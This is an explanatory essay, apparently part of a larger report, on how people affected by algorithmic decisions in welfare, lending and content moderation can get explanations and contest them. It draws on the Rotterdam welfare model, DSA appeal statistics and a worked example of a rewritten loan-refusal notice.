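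A likely reason for the pattern is that a stroke patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, whereas a suspect and the police may be opponents. But the witnesses also differed. The medical sessions included a kidney patient and a worker from a stroke charity, while the sessions on hiring and justice heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts but no rejected applicants.

In *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, McGrath (2021) interprets the juries' results as ambivalence rather than a clear preference for accuracy. The kidney votes fit this interpretation. 33 jurors chose the system that gave no explanation, but 13 thought an explanation was at least fairly important for the patient. The jurors also had to accept that explanations reduce accuracy, which Rudin disputes for many decisions based on tables of data.

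*Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute on consultations with the public and industry, includes the juries' findings. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields instead of a general right to explanation. This evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the jurors were choosing which system to buy. Someone who would buy the accurate system might still want an explanation if it decided against her.

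### Do counterfactuals weaken the public?

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what to change, and its defenders say this gives her more control over her life. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that it also gives the state more control over the applicant, because she can reach her goal only by following advice she has no way to question.

Pamuk's example is child protection. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. Suppose a similar system told parents that they could keep their child if they moved home or gave up alcohol. They could hardly refuse, even if they had no idea why moving would make the child safer. The advice would also imply that they were at fault, and by complying they would reinforce the pattern the model had found and make it harder to reform.

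Pamuk thinks counterfactuals reveal almost nothing to the wider public. When Britain cancelled school exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used an algorithm to assign A-level grades, which decide university places. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A counterfactual would have shown each of these students that they needed to rank higher in their school to get a better grade. Pamuk argues that the public instead benefited from learning how officials' decisions to limit grade inflation and rely on schools' past results had produced this pattern. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned.

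Pamuk therefore wants governments to give "system-level justifications", which explain why a system pursues its particular goal, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. The officials who chose the system should have to defend it in public, using standards that citizens can argue about, not just those already in law.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano offer a good defence of counterfactuals, though. They argue that people can't make long-term plans if an opaque bureaucracy can upset those plans without offering a way to recover. An immigrant who learns how many days she must spend in the country can act on that this year, whereas a campaign against the rule may take ten years. Pamuk accepts that counterfactuals give people this ability to act but objects to their drawbacks. Much of the problem comes from giving people only a counterfactual, which an agency can avoid by also publishing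 its reasons for the rule.

People can also pool their counterfactuals. Pamuk discusses a US policy, announced in 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support of terrorist groups and revoking the visas of students it flags. A student might learn from a counterfactual that she would have kept her visa if she had not posted a certain slogan. Pamuk fears that such notices would frighten other students into silence, and they probably would. But a newspaper that collected 50 of them would also have strong evidence that the government was punishing political speech. To find out how many people had posted the slogan and kept their visas, the newspaper would still need data on everyone the system had checked.

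### What campaigners and journalists use

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the UK has required central government departments to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024. In March 2025 a parliamentary committee complained that the British register had held only 33 records that January. A campaigner could not assume that a department had no such system just because the register did not list one.

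There is little evidence about whether the public reads algorithm registers. In 2021, the researchers Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen responded to praise for the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers by warning that such registers could encourage "ethics theater". A register would be more useful if each entry named the official responsible, gave the error rates for different groups, and linked to the tests. Agencies could also print the entry's web address on every decision letter and count how many people visit it.

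Publishing technical material does not guarantee a public debate. Allegheny County has been unusually open about its model, and outside researchers have studied it closely and disagree about whether it is racially biased. Pamuk objects that the debate stayed among experts, since county officials never defended their choices in a forum that reached the families most affected.

Journalists can sometimes connect a person's details to a model's output. In March 2023, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an examination of a model that Rotterdam had used to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model scored about 30,000 people a year using 315 characteristics. The journalists had obtained both the model and its training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations, so they could change one detail about a person and see how the score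 changed.

Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. Some inputs were caseworkers' impressions, including of a person's appearance. For certain comments, the model used only whether the caseworker had written something, so praise could have the same effect as criticism. No recipient could have learned this from her own letter, and one who received a favourable comment would have had no reason to complain about it.

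Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the city's own auditors warned about possible bias, so the investigation did not cause the suspension. The city deserves some credit for disclosing the model, because other authorities that Lighthouse approached revealed much less. Journalists who depend on such cooperation will tend to expose the more open governments first.

Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model and tested it on real applications in 2023. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, the city had corrected an earlier bias against people of foreign nationality, but in the trial the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. The city could not easily dismiss these results, and it abandoned the model. A council representing benefit recipients had already opposed the project for a more basic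 reason, which better error rates would not have addressed. It objected to the city treating recipients as suspects in this way.

### A rewritten notice

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with artificial intelligence* (2022) gives organisations practical advice on explaining decisions to the people affected, and includes a worked example about a cancer diagnosis. An applicant who is refused a loan needs a notice that they can also use to challenge the lender.

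The applicant in the earlier example scored 44 and needed 60. A typical notice might say only, "We cannot approve your application because you did not reach the required credit score." The version below lists all the data, because readers rarely notice omissions. It gives the points in her favour as well as those against, and treats correcting a mistake and improving her finances separately. The last part is for anyone who wants to dispute the formula. The test figures are invented.

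| Heading | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Our decision | We refused your loan application on 3 November. A computer program made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. You scored 44, and we lend to people who score at least 60. |
| The data we used | Your income: €35,000 a year, from your application. Your time at your address: two years, from a credit agency. Missed payments: one, from the same agency, whose name and address are below. We used nothing else. |
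| What decided your score | Everyone starts with 20 points. Your income added 28 and your time at your address added 6. The missed payment took away 10. We count time at an address because our past customers who had moved recently repaid less often. |
| What would change the result | If our data are wrong, tell us about every mistake at once, because two corrections together may change the result when neither would alone. Without the missed payment, you would score 54. Each extra year at your address adds 3 points. If our data are right, you would pass with an income of €55,000 and no other changes. You can try other combinations on our website. |
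| How to object | Write to our lending review office by 3 December. The reviewer can approve your loan. You can send proof of a mistake, explain why a fact should not count against you, or object to the way we score people. You can also complain to the data protection authority. |
| How well the formula works | We tested it on 10,000 past customers. It would have refused 2,000 of them, and 1,500 of those repaid in full. Our website gives the results by age and sex, our reasons for using the formula, and the name of the director responsible for it. |

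## Hearing the challenge and correcting the decision

The applicant with the rewritten notice knows her score, the data behind it and the address of the lending review office. How much this helps her depends on what the office does with her letter. The office may have nobody who can approve a loan, or it may correct her file but keep refusing other applicants affected by the same mistake.

### The steps of a challenge

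*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*, by Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, summarises Lyons and colleagues' model of how people contest decisions. In this model, the organisation tells the person about the decision, explains it and tells her that she can contest it, and she has a way to start a review. Somebody must settle beforehand what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable for the decision and what kind of review applies.

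That model ends with the review, but the person also needs a reasoned answer, and the organisation should look for other people with the same problem. The table applies each step to the housing claimant and gives a case in which that step failed or nearly failed.

| Step | What the housing claimant needs | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter saying that a risk score decided her claim and where to object | The Dutch SyRI register could list people for two years without their knowledge |
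| Access to the record | Her score, the data behind it and her file | Corey Pickett needed an appeal court's order before his expert could read TrueAllele's code |
| Time and help | Enough weeks to find proof, and someone to advise her | The Austrian phone customer needed years of litigation to contest the refusal of a €10 contract |
| A reviewer able to overrule | An official who may ignore the score | A judge doubted that Houston's hearing officers could freely disregard teachers' scores |
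| A reasoned answer | A reply that deals with her sister's note | A German loan consultant told a customer with no debts that there must be an entry he didn't know about |
| Correction of similar cases | A check on everyone else refused for moving house | Parliament had to quash most of the Horizon convictions by statute |

A failure early in the process of contesting a decision tends to hide later failures. For example, people who didn't know they were on SyRI's register never found out whether anyone would have heard their challenge.

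### Rights, tools and working habits

A law can spell these steps out or leave them to whoever runs the appeals. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, call the first approach a contestation rule and the second a contestation standard. They also distinguish laws that only set a procedure from laws that give people grounds for winning. A procedural rule might give the housing claimant 30 days to object and the agency 14 days to answer. A substantive rule would also require the agency to cancel any refusal based on false data.

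The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR is close to a pure standard, so it can fit cases that lawmakers did not foresee. But the organisation that made the decision fills in the details, and it has little reason to choose ones that will cost it money. Hirsbrunner and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the organisation, which seems right when the organisation holds nearly all the evidence.

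In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan focus more on the professionals who use the software, such as lawyers who let a program pick out the relevant documents in a lawsuit. They doubt that transparency and explanations are enough. The program takes its rules from data rather than experts, people often can't read those rules, and it may treat the same person differently at different times. They want professionals to be able to question such systems while using them, so that less depends on expensive litigation afterwards. In the housing agency, an official could then object to counting changes of address before anyone lost an allowance because of it.

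*Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) defines contestability as openness and responsiveness to dispute. Its framework covers a system's whole life, from the business case to monitoring after launch. It distinguishes features, such as explanations, human review and tools that let outsiders examine the system, from practices, such as quality checks after launch and oversight by third parties.

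In Amsterdam, cars with cameras read licence plates to enforce parking rules, and a driver who doesn't pay within five minutes may get a fine. The city realised only after launch that some of these drivers had a good excuse, such as unloading at the kerb. It added a parking inspector, who now looks at four photographs before issuing a fine, and a website where drivers can see the pictures and object. A better explanation of how the software reads plates would not have helped a delivery driver, because the software had read the plate correctly and the original procedure had no step for considering the driver's excuse.

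### What a human reviewer adds

Human reviewers, whom lawmakers often treat as the main safeguard, can rely on software too much or too little. Kluttz and colleagues cite research on decision-support systems that found both over-reliance, including the deference known as automation bias, and under-reliance. Letting reviewers see how the software works may not help. In the experiments described earlier, seeing inside a model made people worse at noticing its large mistakes.

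Reviewers can do as much damage by deferring too little to software as by deferring too much. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer corrects 60 of those 100. If she also reverses 10% of the 900 correct refusals, she removes 60 mistakes and adds 90, so the total rises from 100 to 130. The agency might accept that, because wrongly paying someone is often less harmful than wrongly refusing them. But to make that choice, it needs to count the 90 new mistakes as well as the 60 corrected ones.

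A reviewer is most likely to help when she has information the software lacked. The Amsterdam inspector may see a van with its doors open, and a housing officer can read the sister's note. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data that produced it can add little beyond her opinion of the software. She should probably read the file before she sees the score, so that the score doesn't shape her reading. She also needs enough time, and a manager who won't hold her reversals against her. The agency could test these arrangements with the planted appeals suggested earlier, as long as it plants correct refusals as well as faulty ones.

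### Billions of decisions on online platforms

By far the largest record of reasons and appeals comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its public database of platforms' reasons, described earlier, listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to Brandes. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must state its reasons and let the user appeal internally, and it may not decide those appeals by automated means alone. Users can then go to an independent dispute body.

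#### The quality of the reasons

*Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that each statement must identify the legal or contractual ground, explain how it applies, and disclose any use of automation. Few of the public entries would help anyone contest a decision. None of the 25 that Brandes examined indicates whether anybody could reproduce the decision. One has the French word for "empty" in the compulsory field for the facts. A more useful entry records the removal of a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that it doesn't use, which the developer could check in minutes. The notices that users receive may contain more than the public entries do.

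In *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) review larger studies, which found that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law and that much of the free text is formulaic. In one analysis, nearly half of the platforms supplied nothing meaningful beyond a compulsory category. Ranucci and colleagues think the database's design is partly responsible. One of its 17 categories is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which a platform can always choose truthfully because it covers everything the platform's terms prohibit.

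Even basic facts about how platforms moderate content are doubtful. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but listed no fully automated actions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) counts 184 million statements from Facebook and only 220,000 from X. Per monthly user, Facebook filed about 200 times as many. X may moderate much less or report much less, and the totals don't show which. Platforms and regulators were still discussing such inconsistencies on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

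#### How often appeals succeed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives official totals. *DSA appeals*, a blog analysis of the platforms' own reports, gives a more recent figure for internal appeals. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the busiest outside bodies.

| Type of appeal | Period | Decisions reversed |
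|---|---|---|
| Internal, all platforms | First two years of the DSA | 30% of 165 million |
| Internal, where platforms disclosed the outcome | July to December 2025 | 39.1% of 45.3 million |
| Outside bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | January to June 2025 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% of about 2,900 |

Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions that year. In 72% of them, the platform didn't send the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Users won 59% of the cases in which the Centre reviewed the content, and counting the defaults as wins would raise that rate to 88%. Users with suspended accounts fared worst, as the Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had reviewed the content in fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in about a third of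 the cases it reviewed.

Most suspended users' challenges, then, failed for lack of access to the record. Many other users got no remedy, because platforms must engage with outside dispute bodies in good faith but need not obey them. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports 2025 figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ended up treating the content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. People who complained about Meta got what they wanted less than 7% of the time. Eder, Russo and their colleagues work for User Rights and for a company that sells moderation services, so they have an interest in closer cooperation from platforms, but Meta's 13% is still alarmingly low.

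Regulators have begun to act on the earlier steps. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made binding Meta's promises to simplify reports and appeals within four months. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). The promises should lead to more complaints, but they don't oblige Meta to follow an outside body's decision.

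### Reading appeal figures

A 30% reversal rate on appeal doesn't prove that a platform's appeals work, or that 30% of its decisions are wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims in a year. Claimants appeal 2,000 of the refusals (2%), and reviewers reverse 800 of those (40%). If every reversal is right, the appeals have corrected 800 mistakes.

To find out how many mistakes it made, the agency has to check refusals that nobody appealed. If a random audit finds that 10% of all refusals are wrong, there were about 10,000 mistakes and appeals fixed 8% of them. The critic's method would have overestimated the number of mistakes at 40,000, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The agency might boast that reviewers reversed only 0.8% of its refusals, but that would be just as misleading.

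The audit does not need to be large. If a random sample of 1,000 refusals contains 100 mistakes, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The true error rate is then probably between 8.1% and 11.9%, which means appeals fixed between 7% and 10% of the mistakes.

The reversal rate can fall while the agency corrects more mistakes. Suppose the agency writes clearer letters, and the next year 6% of people appeal and 30% of them win. The reversal rate has dropped from 40% to 30%, but the agency has corrected 1,800 mistakes instead of 800. Conversely, the agency could raise the rate by making appeals so tiresome that only people with overwhelming cases file them.

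Success rates also vary widely between groups of appellants. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026) cites tests by the organisation HateAid, which reported illegal content to platforms and used their internal complaint systems when they rejected its reports. Its complaints succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, far below the averages for all users. Platforms may have become less willing to reverse their decisions, or HateAid may have sent them harder cases.

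Most appeal systems also miss mistakes in the person's favour, since nobody appeals against a loan they should not have got. The DSA is unusual in letting people challenge a platform's decision to leave a post up. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 63% of those cases, compared with 52% of the cases about removed content, so a system that allowed appeals only against removals would have missed many of the platforms' mistakes.

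### Who pays, and what happens when appeals become free to write

The design of the EU's outside bodies draws heavily on a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes the experiment, in which an outside appeal made platforms' decisions more accurate, but under particular conditions. The complainant paid a fee that was more than negligible. If she won, the platform refunded it and paid the dispute body, and the decision was binding.

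The final law dropped both the binding decisions and a compulsory fee. Users can choose among eleven bodies, so any body that charges them will lose cases to one that doesn't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never collected it, and Hungary cut its fee of about €10 to zero in March 2026. Platforms now pay whether they win or lose. Sullivan and colleagues, who write from an industry partnership that includes platforms, argue that this arrangement rewards bodies for quantity over quality.

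A platform that pays only for the appeals it loses can save money by making better decisions. If it pays for every appeal, it may save just as much by hiding the appeal form. A fee refunded to people who win also discourages weak cases more than strong ones. With a €10 fee, someone with a 60% chance of winning loses €4 on average, while someone with a 5% chance loses €9.50. But this works only if people can judge their chances and afford the fee. A housing claimant who has never seen her score can do neither, so a welfare agency should charge nothing and pay more for the appeals it loses.

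Language models may upset these calculations, because they can draft a plausible appeal in seconds for someone with no case at all. Suppose an agency's reviewers can read 2,000 appeals a year properly and 20,000 arrive. Each appeal then gets a tenth of the attention, which harms the people with good cases. Dispute bodies already spend much of their effort deciding which cases are admissible. User Rights rejected 4,281 of its 8,749 cases in 2025 as inadmissible. Eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe grew ninefold between April 2025 and March 2026, but that doesn't show a surge in machine-written appeals, because the Centre had begun to accept new kinds of dispute and attributes its busiest month to user groups.

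Rejecting appeals because software wrote them would be a mistake. These tools help people who write badly or don't speak the official language, and a true objection is just as valid when software writes it. An agency could instead ask each person to name the item in the record that is wrong and attach any proof they have. A real claimant can do this in a few minutes, but it is hard for a program without the claimant's documents. The agency could also group appeals that raise the same point and decide that point once.

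### Repairing the rule

In the example of 100,000 refusals, suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 mistakes come from a single fault, such as treating changes of address as a sign of ineligibility. If the people who win their appeals are typical of those wrongly refused, about 480 of the 800 successful appeals involve that fault. An agency that closes each file separately will have paid those 480 people and left 5,520 others without an allowance, although it has the information to identify them. If its records listed the grounds for every case in the same format, as described earlier, it could find them with one search.

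Like Citron, Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that one challenge can expose a systemic error, and adds that this can save the government money in the long run. But someone has to establish what went wrong, and quick settlements often skip this step. In 35.8% of the cases that User Rights completed, the platform backed down at the start, before any ruling. The user gets the post or account back sooner, but there is no finding that would help the next person. Appeals Centre Europe's 7,378 default decisions don't produce one either. A dispute body could ask platforms that settle to state the mistake in a sentence, and could then publish a count for each type of mistake.

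Individual appeals are least useful when, as in the French welfare example, the agency may have applied a bad rule correctly. A reviewer who can decide only one case usually can't strike down the risk score. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* therefore proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, a tenants' association could argue on behalf of everyone who rents that the score shouldn't count changes of address. It could use the agency's statistics as evidence instead of one member's bank statements.

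Groups can also object before a system starts work. Hirsbrunner and colleagues describe a proposal by Marco Almada to let people contest the assumptions and design choices at each stage of development. If Amsterdam had asked delivery drivers about its parking cameras, one of them would very likely have mentioned unloading. Early consultation will miss some faults, so after launch the agency also needs a rule that makes it act on what appeals reveal. For example, whenever a claimant wins, the agency could be given a month to find every other refusal made on the same ground. It would have to reopen those cases without waiting for anyone to ask, and publish how many it found.
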